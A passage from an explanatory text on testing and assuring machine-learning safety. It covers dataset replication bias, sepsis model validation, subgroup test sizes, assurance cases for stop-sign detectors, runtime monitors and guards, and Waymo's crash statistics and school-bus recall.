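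Reweighting doesn't help if the images within each category also change. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed how small a change can cause this problem. They built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in about the same years, matched the mix of categories, and gave paid workers the original instructions for checking labels. They then ran existing networks on 10,000 of the new images.

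Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The network with the best original score dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval from the original test, 82.5 to 83.2 percent, allowed for chance in the selection of images but not for a difference between the two selection procedures.

The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older ones did, because each extra point of accuracy on the original images brought about 1.1 points on the new ones. If the networks had adapted to the original test set over years of reuse, the newest should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

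Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the way the replication measured image quality. It used the share of workers who agreed that a photograph showed the labelled object. Eight out of ten sampled workers might accept a photograph that only 60 percent of all workers would accept. A team that matches photographs by the sampled workers' answers will therefore choose some that are harder than they appear, and will choose more of them if its initial pool is poorer. After measuring again and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues accounted for all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

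This largely rules out the explanation that the networks had failed to generalise, but it also makes it harder to argue that test data are representative. Careful researchers tried to reproduce a distribution using its documentation, and a subtle selection bias still lowered the measured accuracy by about 8 percentage points. A developer who overlooked such a bias would have no reason to widen the confidence interval.

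### A sepsis model at different hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can cause organ failure, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a supplier of electronic medical records, sells a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression model with fixed coefficients, so it applied the same formula to every patient. Independent evaluations found that it performed poorly.

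External validation means testing a model on data from places that weren't involved in developing it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the model's first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of this spread may come from how researchers defined sepsis or scored the predictions rather than from differences between patients. A hospital that bought the model still could not tell from another hospital's result how well it would work on its own wards.

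Epic released a second version in November 2022, which is trained on local data. This should reduce the difference between training and use, and the results have improved. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and a large share of the alerts were false. The study recommends that each institution validate the model locally.

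The AUC also does not depend on how common the disease is, so the same AUC can correspond to very different shares of correct alerts at different hospitals. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 15 percent of other patients. If 5 percent of patients have sepsis, 22 percent of the model's alerts are correct. At a hospital where only 2 percent have it, 10 percent are correct, and the staff may start to ignore the alerts.

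### Near-duplicates in the test set

The sepsis model also shows how a test set can look larger than it is. If the model makes 100 predictions for each of 1,000 patients, the evaluation has 100,000 predictions but only 1,000 patients. If a patient's symptoms lead to a wrong prediction at noon, they will probably lead to another an hour later. Counting by patient avoids this duplication, but if researchers keep only each patient's highest score, they may count an alert that came too late as a success.

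The chest X-ray collection has an average of 3.6 images per patient, and video from a car has far more duplication. The correction for clustered samples gives an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would provide the same information. It depends on the correlation between errors within a cluster, and a test with no failures provides no errors from which to estimate that correlation. If all the images from each drive succeeded or failed together, 10,000 images from 100 drives would have an effective sample size of 100. Without other evidence about the correlation, the safe choice is to use the number of drives as the sample size.

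Near-duplicates also make rare conditions easier to miss. Suppose the condition that occurs once in 10,000 cases lasts for a whole drive. A team that collects 10,000 images from separate drives has a 37 percent chance of missing it. If the team takes 100 images from each of 100 drives instead, the chance rises to 99 percent. The other 1 percent of such tests will usually contain 100 failures, which makes the estimated failure rate 100 times too high.

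Near-duplicates that appear in both the training and test data cause a different problem. Suppose a team cuts each scene into ten almost identical frames and puts a random 80 percent of all frames into the training set. The chance that a test frame has no near-copy in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. However many frames the test contained, it would measure how well the network recognises scenes it has already seen. The same thing happens when one patient's X-rays are split between the two sets. Assigning each drive or patient entirely to one set prevents this.

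### The cost of a separate bound for each subgroup

If averages hide weak subgroups, developers can test each subgroup separately. The National Academies committee recommends testing scenarios this way. It concludes that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards because they rely on assumptions that discount rare events. It also concludes that developers must verify accuracy throughout the operating conditions.

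The number of test approaches needed depends on how finely developers divide the conditions. Suppose the airport sign detector must meet its limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 in every subgroup. Showing this takes 15,000 approaches without a miss in each subgroup. The team describes every approach by nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the runway is wet. In the table's last column, the rarer answer for each condition occurs 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

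| The limit must hold for | Approaches if the team can balance all the conditions | Approaches if the team records at random |
|---|---|---|
| All approaches together | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Each condition separately | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Each combination of two conditions | 60,000 | 6 million |
| Each combination of three conditions | 120,000 | 120 million |
| Each combination of all nine conditions | 7.7 million | 7.7 quadrillion |

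The balanced design needs surprisingly few approaches to cover pairs and triples because each approach counts towards many combinations at once. But the team still has to find or stage thousands of approaches in rare conditions, and it needs a separate random sample or known frequencies of the conditions to estimate the average failure rate.

Good systems also fail such tests more often. The chance of wrongly accepting a system that exceeds the limit in some subgroup stays at 5 percent or less, because the system has to pass in every subgroup. But a system whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74 percent chance of passing in one subgroup and only a 17 percent chance of passing in six separate ones. To raise that chance, the team has to allow a few failures in each subgroup and run more tests.

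A looser limit for each subgroup requires far fewer approaches. With 30 successful approaches in a subgroup, the team can be 95 percent confident that the system misses fewer than one sign in ten there. Doing this for all 512 combinations of the nine conditions takes 15,360 approaches, about as many as the original test of the average. If a combination always causes failure, the first approach under it would reveal the problem. Developers could therefore test a strict limit on the average and a loose limit on every listed subgroup with roughly twice as many approaches as the average alone requires. This would rule out the most extreme concentrations of risk among the listed conditions, though it would not make the risks equal.

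The scooter's canopy would probably not be on any list. A team can put an upper bound on how often unlisted conditions occur in total by watching for unfamiliar cases in a random sample, as the Bremen researchers did with their classes of images. But that bound is an average over everyone in the town. Even if it were as low as one case in 10,000, the woman on the scooter would still be such a case every time she crossed the road.

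## Combining test results with design evidence and runtime checks

Testing the pedestrian detector can protect the woman on the scooter only if somebody has thought of her canopy. A radar that makes the car brake for anything solid might protect her without recognising the canopy. A developer who wants credit for such a measure has to explain how it changes the conclusion drawn from the test results. Developers usually do this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

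### From a broad claim to a measured rate

An assurance case begins with a broad claim, such as "the car responds safely to stop signs." Engineers break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method called Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It permits five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim with an equivalent one, splitting it into parts, calculating it from other values, and attaching evidence to it.

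Engineers must also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a residual risk. One defeater for the stop-sign claim might be that all the test photographs came from another country. This helps because, as Chen and colleagues note, engineers sometimes write the argument only after making the decisions it is supposed to justify.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) divides the safety case for a learned component into two branches. In one, developers argue that they have reduced errors as far as is reasonably practicable, and in the other, that the probability of a dangerous error is below a set target. Careful design belongs in the first branch because it can make the error rate low but does not measure how often the remaining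 errors will occur in use.

### A stop-sign detector from requirement to claim

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for a self-driving car. Safety analysis of the whole vehicle first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the designers decide how many detections the car needs. The car's braking distance determines how early it needs them.

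The detector must therefore find and correctly locate stop signs on the car's path in 95 percent of frames where one is within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections and limit position error to 1.2 metres.

The 95 percent figure, like Pai's limit on single images, allows a network to miss the same 5 percent of signs every time, so the developer still has to test whole approaches to a sign.

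Hawkins then translates the three requirements into one target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the network reports. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. A stricter confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall.

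A score of 0.90 does not guarantee 95 percent detection. A network that finds 90 percent of signs with no false alarms, and can't find the rest at any confidence threshold, has an average precision of 0.90 but misses twice as many signs as the requirement allows. Hawkins says developers must justify the threshold against the original requirements, but the example includes no calculation that does this. It would be simpler to report the detection rate, the false detection rate and the position error separately.

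Under the data requirements, images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs used on UK roads. Annotators must draw each box around the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Every type of sign needs the same number of examples, and the data must include each viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

The last requirement is very demanding. With four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for the other factors, there are 1,728 combinations. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. Covering every type in every combination just once would take 74,304 images, although some combinations are impossible.

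The images come from Germany. The developers remove signs that the UK doesn't use, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class, discard surplus speed-limit signs and add synthetic images of heavy rain where they have too few. These steps correct the mix of signs, but the backgrounds still show German streets. Germans drive on the right, so roadside signs typically appear on the opposite side of the image from where they would in the UK. An assessor could list this difference in sign position as a defeater.

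Developers next train many candidate networks, starting from one used in an autonomous truck. They discard those that fail on an internal test set and choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. People who took no part in development then create a separate verification set. Evaluating the chosen network on this set avoids the bias that comes from selecting it by its internal test results.

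The verification set deliberately contains extra images of extreme conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This makes it useful for finding weaknesses, but its overall score does not estimate performance in ordinary driving. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the scale used in the test. Engineers would still have to find out what density of real fog this represents. Hawkins suggests that verification might lead them to limit the fog in which the car may operate.

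The final claim is that the detector satisfies its safety requirements within the defined conditions. Hawkins calls the argument compelling, and it gives an assessor a clear record of what the developers did and why, but it is incomplete as a numerical argument. The test supports a score of 0.90 on a particular set of images. An assessor would need further evidence to get from that score to a claim about 95 percent of frames, and from that claim to a rate of missed signs per 1,000 miles.

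### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022), such a case must show that, for inputs satisfying the assumptions about where and how the system operates, the output meets its safety guarantee with at least a set probability. This requirement is close in form to Pai's sum over inputs. Nobody knows the probability of every input on a busy street, so developers use the failure rate in testing as a substitute.

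The measured rate may differ from the true one. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call the lack of knowledge about this difference an assurance gap. They look for its causes in three kinds of assertion:

| Assertion | What it means | Example for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The stated conditions and assumptions are valid | Rain, fog, glare and the other listed features include everything that matters on UK roads |
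| Evidence | The results are trustworthy and relevant | Synthetic fog affects the network as real fog does |
| Inference | The evidence, if sound, supports the claim | A score of 0.90 implies detection in 95 percent of frames |

More test images would not settle any of these examples. Burton and Herd explain why with a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest level is chance variation, and the second is the uncertainty that a confidence interval expresses. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth is doubt about whether anyone understands the situation well enough to assign probabilities. A team could measure a detection rate of 95 percent to within a tenth of a percentage point and still have serious doubts at the upper two levels.

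The paper applies the analysis to a network that recognises pedestrians. The network's developers have no complete definition of a pedestrian, so they can't be sure that their requirements or data cover every kind. One remedy is to require the system to detect every obstacle instead, human or not. That would help the woman on the scooter, because the system would no longer have to classify her correctly.

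Adding a detector for unfamiliar images creates new doubts of all three kinds. The developers must define what counts as familiar, measure how well the detector works on images that are rare by definition, and show that unfamiliar images cause a substantial share of the failures. If those images cause only a small share, even a perfect detector would barely reduce the failure rate.

Burton and Herd conclude that current methods cannot produce a convincing safety argument when the environment, the task and the model are all highly uncertain. A network that nobody can interpret may be acceptable for a simple, well-defined task. For harder tasks, they recommend starting with tight operating restrictions and relaxing them as experience accumulates. Their method is good at locating the weakest step in an argument, but an assessor can't use it to calculate how much that step adds to the failure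 rate.

### A formula for labels, scope and monitoring

Kläs and colleagues put numbers on some of these doubts. Their example is also a stop-sign detector, intended for public streets in Germany. The dangerous event is that the network misses a stop sign and nothing warns the rest of the car that the answer may be wrong. Their equations combine into

P(missed sign without a warning) ≤ (*t* + *w*)(1 − *o* − *d*) + *o*(1 − *c*)

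Here *t* is the test's upper bound on the failure rate, *w* is the share of test images with wrong labels, and *o* is the probability of use outside the intended scope. A runtime monitor catches a share *d* of the network's failures within the scope, and another check catches a share *c* of the uses outside it.

The target miss rate is 0.002. If no other factors are considered, the network must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 images of stop signs to meet this target at 99.99 percent confidence. The table adds the other factors one at a time.

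| Factor added | Assumed value | Highest permitted *t* |
|---|---|---|
| None, test results only | | 0.0020 |
| Use outside the scope | *o* = 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Monitor for the network's failures | *d* = 0.30 | 0.0021 |
| Location check for cars outside Germany | *c* = 0.495 | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels | *w* = 0.001 | 0.0015 |

Scope has a large effect because the formula assumes that the network always fails outside it. Kläs and colleagues make this assumption because nobody can representatively sample everything outside the scope. They would estimate *o* from fleet records and expert judgement, and expect it to grow as signs and streets change. If *o* exceeded 0.002 and nothing detected the out-of-scope uses, even a perfect test result would not be enough to meet the target.

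The value of *d* comes from the network's own failures. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5 percent, with a lower confidence bound of 30 percent. For *c*, half of all uses outside the scope are trips abroad, and a GPS check catches 99 percent of those.

The formula cautiously assumes that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure, but it also assumes that the monitor catches 30 percent of these hidden failures. The monitor's 85 successes were all on failures that the labels had revealed, and the hidden ones may be harder to catch. If the monitor catches none of them, the permitted *t* falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011.

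Kläs and colleagues leave general-purpose detectors of unfamiliar inputs out of the calculation. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on familiar images, but they have no representative sample of unfamiliar images with which to measure its detection rate. The paper recommends using these detectors as a last line of defence without quantifying their benefit. The calculation can include the GPS check because its developers can estimate how often cars cross a border and how often GPS would detect the crossing.

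### Testing the neighbourhood of each image

A network may classify a photograph correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues therefore combine the operational profile with tests of local robustness, meaning how consistently the network gives the correct answer for small variations of an input. They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. As in Wiesbrock's reweighting, they then weight the network's error rate in each cell by the cell's probability in operation.

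They first tried the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, a problem of the kind Braband and Schäbe had described, in which points in a square belong to two groups. The closest points from different groups were about 0.004 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 62,500 cells of that width. They estimated each cell's probability from the density of the collected points and tested random points within each cell.

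The estimated failure probability was 0.0049, whereas the network's ordinary test error was 0.018. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the network is robust. The gap may also arise because they take the network's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled points, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell appears to make no errors there. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions. Errors in those regions are the systematic errors that matter most, so the lower figure should not replace the test error.

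Their confidence bound also looks too tight. They report an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5 percent confidence and a variance of 0.000004, but their formula gives a bound of about 0.009 for that variance.

Photographs are harder to handle because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, far too many to divide the input space into cells. In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects in a tank, such as a pipe and an oil barrel. The researchers trained a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from these, and tested a random selection of small regions around recorded images. They also tried the method on a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of sign.

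The estimates stabilized as the researchers tested more regions, but this shows only that the error from sampling a limited number of regions had become small. The calculation did not include uncertainty in the profile or in the robustness estimates. The researchers also assumed that the recorded images were representative of operation and that variations within a region were evenly distributed, which real changes in light may not be. For the underwater vehicle, they removed images that showed more than one object. They assessed only classification, although the vehicle also had to locate objects, detect them in time and track them. They suggested human divers as the benchmark for a safety target, but had little historical data on how well divers perform.

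Training the wheeled robot's network to resist small disturbances reduced its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The results suggested that such training can make a system less reliable overall, which is a reason not to rely on robustness alone.

### Comparing live inputs with training data

All these estimates are made before release. SafeML, a method from Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues, checks during operation whether incoming data still resemble the training data. For each feature, such as the brightness of a colour, it computes a cumulative distribution curve, which shows the share of values below each level, for both the live data and the training data. It then measures the distance between the two curves. If the distance is too large, the system stops relying on the network.

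Someone has to choose how many inputs to compare and how large a distance to allow. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues used a statistical power calculation, which gives the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. In a driving simulator, the calculation gave 91 samples, which they increased to 120. Collecting these took four seconds, during which Pai's aircraft would travel about 62 metres, more than three times the distance in which it has to recognise a sign. Such a monitor could detect that fog has come down, but not that the network is about to miss a particular sign.

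In the simulator, Farhad and colleagues gave the monitor the easy task of distinguishing batches in which the network got all 120 samples wrong from batches in which it got at least 80 percent right. The balance of correct and false alarms was still much worse for simulated dangerous driving than for moderate driving. On photographs of German traffic signs, the distances completely separated right answers from wrong ones. But most of the wrong answers involved a type of sign that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, the kind of novelty SafeML is meant to detect.

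*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to single images. The system controls a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a leader at close range and read speed-limit signs. It compares each image with training images of the sign the network predicts. A Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain facts affect one another's probabilities, combines the result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors.

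When SafeML flags an image, the vehicle can stop relying on the sign and fall back on simpler adaptive cruise control. In one example, speed and distance were normal, but the flag raised the probability of a critical failure of the learned component to 54 percent and triggered the fallback. Without SafeML, "fully safe" was still the most probable state in some cases where the network had misread the sign.

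The experiment shows that the fallback works as designed, but it provides little evidence about how often the monitor is right. Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on images that the network had misclassified. They report occasional missed failures, and the network had read the sign correctly in two of the eight flagged cases in their main comparison.

False alarms could be frequent in ordinary driving. The monitor flags an image if a test on any of three colour channels has a p-value of 0.01 or less. Even if the tests worked perfectly, they would flag 1 to 3 percent of familiar images. The real figure could be much higher, because a single photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than a collection of them. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard a false alarm as harmless because it only makes the vehicle more cautious. That is reasonable if false alarms are occasional, but a platoon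 that kept switching modes would lose much of its purpose.

SafeML also cannot detect errors on inputs that resemble the training data. The chest X-ray network did badly on patients without a drain, even though the training data contained such patients. A monitor that compared their X-rays with those data would probably not have raised an alarm.

### Whether the monitor fails when the network does

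A monitor's value depends on how it performs on the inputs that the network gets wrong. As with two detectors, multiplying the separately measured failure rates of the network and the monitor is correct only if the network's failures are no harder for the monitor to detect than the images in the monitor's own test.

Kläs and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring the monitor on the network's own failures. A couple of hundred failures are enough to support a modest claim, such as that the monitor catches 30 percent of them. To show with 95 percent confidence that it catches 99.9 percent, the team would need about 3,000 failures, and the monitor would have to catch every one. At 2 failures per 1,000 signs, collecting that many would mean testing 1.5 million signs. By the zero-failure rule, testing the network and monitor together would take the same number of signs, so measuring the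 monitor separately does not reduce the testing needed for strong claims.

Engineers could produce failures faster by adding artificial fog to images, but a monitor may detect artificial fog more easily than the natural conditions that make the network fail. Its measured success rate would then be too high.

A network and its monitor are likely to share some failures. They often use the same camera, so a drop of water on the lens can affect both. SafeML also uses the network's training data as its standard of what is normal. If annotators overlooked signs in photographs of wet taxiways at dusk, the network may learn to ignore those signs, and the monitor will accept similar images because they resemble the training data.

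The stop-sign system includes a simpler check, which rejects images that are too dark, too noisy or affected by a damaged sensor. Engineers can write and verify such rules by conventional methods. The rules don't inherit errors from the training data, but they catch only problems that somebody listed. A conventional second channel, as Gleirscher and colleagues recommend for trains, provides more diversity, but both channels still have to detect the same obstacle in the same weather.

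### Resting the safety case on a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the learned component as little as possible. They think confidence in a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which nobody has for a large network. They would surround the network with guards, simpler components that block dangerous actions, and base the safety case on those guards where engineers can assure them by conventional methods. On this view, measuring the network's error rate is useful mainly for estimating how often the guards will have to act.

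The taxiway example shows the appeal of this approach. An airport has a map of its restricted areas, and an aircraft can determine its position by satellite. A few lines of conventional code could raise an alert whenever the aircraft approaches a boundary, without using the camera. Glare on wet concrete does not affect this check, so there is a physical reason to expect the check's failures to be largely unrelated to the network's.

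The guard also makes the safety argument less reliant on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose an alert from either the guard or the network is enough to warn the crew, and tests show that the guard fails on at most 1 approach in 5,000. Then the two together miss at most 1 approach in 5,000, no matter how often their failures coincide. That equals Pai's objective of 2 missed signs in 10,000, so the developer could meet it without making any claim about the network.

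But the guard works only for restrictions marked on the map. If airport staff close a taxiway for repairs and put up a temporary sign, the network may be the only component that can detect the sign. For such signs, the developer again needs evidence about the network's error rate.

A guard of this kind is feasible when engineers can define the dangerous condition using quantities that ordinary sensors measure, such as position, speed and distance, and when the system has a safe action available. A platooning vehicle can slow down when its distance sensor shows that the gap is too short, regardless of how the network has classified a sign. A factory robot can stop when anything interrupts a light beam around its workspace. Stopping is much less useful as a safe action for an aircraft in flight.

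Road traffic is harder because many guards would themselves have to interpret the scene, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. A self-parking car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in about 10 metres if it reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It can reasonably stop for any solid object within that distance, even a harmless cardboard box. At 130 km/h, the stopping distance under the same assumptions is about 127 metres. A guard that braked for every radar reflection at that range would brake for bridges, signs and parked cars, and the hard braking could cause rear-end collisions.

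To avoid this, the guard has to determine whether an object is in the car's lane and whether it is dangerous to hit. Engineers can do part of this with conventional geometry, but distinguishing a person from a drifting plastic bag usually takes another learned model. The developer then has to support the guard's error rate with the same kind of test statistics used for the network, and also show how often the two fail together.

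## What the road record of driverless cars shows

Once a driverless car carries passengers, its developer can also use data from real operation, which test data may not match. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published the most such data. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

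### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that operators of automated cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It then estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police records and mileage data from the counties where it operates. The human figures cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

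Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by how much its own cars drive there. It also adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so the true human rate is the police-reported rate divided by 0.68, or 47 percent higher. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment to the human rates of crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

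The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per driver is the right one to compare with a Waymo car's.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
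|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The crash counts come from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals come from the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its own error bars. For injuries and airbag deployments, the intervals are narrow and far below the human rates. Serious crashes are much rarer, with only three in the count, but the difference from the human rate is large enough to be clear. If the human figure is right, three crashes are consistent with a reduction of 85 to 99 percent.

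That row could still change. Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and marks the crash as unknown until it gets one. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent.

The data for individual cities are more limited. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. It also had none in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there, with a 15 percent chance of having none.

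### Deaths

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate that RAND used, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths. Any number of Waymo's three serious crashes, from none to all of them, could have been fatal. If none were, the record would fall just short of RAND's 275-million-mile test. If all three were, Waymo's death rate would be roughly the national average. (RAND's rate also covers freeways and every kind of vehicle, so the comparison is a loose one.)

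When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, the safety engineer Philip Koopman called it disingenuous, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, to suggest that its cars were already saving lives. He estimated that at that pace Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver.

Waymo now provides more than 500,000 rides a week, according to NetChoice, a technology industry group. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and drove about 100 million more in the next six months, or nearly 4 million a week. At that rate, it could cover RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months. RAND's larger test, which could detect a death rate 20 percent below the human one, would still take more than 50 years.

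CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proving safety will take billions of miles in a wider range of settings. That is about right for deaths, but a reduction in injuries can be shown with far fewer miles. Waymo (2026) reported statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments after only 5.4 million miles in Atlanta.

### Which human drivers to compare with

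Like the EU's fatality figure, the human benchmark can be criticized for including drunk and tired drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing current driving. It adds that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The objection is fair, but only a very large correction would reverse the result. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64 percent lower than theirs. To match Waymo's rate, careful drivers would have to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver.

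Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age explains little of the difference in insurance claims between Waymo and human drivers. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

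The correction for unreported crashes matters more. It assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, which is a national estimate. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that it cannot easily give a confidence interval for the estimate. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

The measured reduction in crashes also depends on the city. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Most of the difference between its 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and its 71 percent reduction in Phoenix therefore comes from the human benchmarks. With Phoenix's benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be 66 percent.

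Waymo cannot yet adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This matters because crash rates are higher late at night. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, and analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Using a human benchmark from the same counties makes the comparison fairer, but the result applies only to similar places.

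Waymo produced that comparison itself, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as Waymo found. For crashes of all severities, the reduction was 68 percent overall but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few miles, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. IIHS still had to get the mileage from Waymo, because no federal rule requires operators to publish it.

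Airbag deployments fell by the same 82 percent, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. This counts against another objection, that robotaxis have fewer injuries because they sometimes drive without passengers.

### Crash types

The average also combines very different results for different types of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. Their 88 front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48 percent below the human figure of 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the human total but nearly half of Waymo's.

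This kind of change in the mix can happen without any type of crash becoming more common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the crash types of driverless and human-driven cars, points out that a type's share of crashes grows if its rate falls by less than the total rate, and shrinks if it falls by more. Comparing shares requires no mileage data, so the method works for every operator that files reports with NHTSA, but it doesn't measure how often any of them crashes.

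Front-to-rear crashes include those in which another vehicle hits a Waymo from behind. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the counts don't show how many of these crashes happened after a Waymo braked unnecessarily.

### Passing stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so other traffic had to wait. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

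After media reports that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus, NHTSA opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about 2 million a week. Given that mileage, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles such as buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes wrongly determined that the car was in the way, and the car drove on.

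Waymo knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December its safety board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers do the same, and decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles.

School districts counted more incidents. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo, NHTSA cited 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the Austin count had reached 23, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026)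 that the violations had continued after the recall. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

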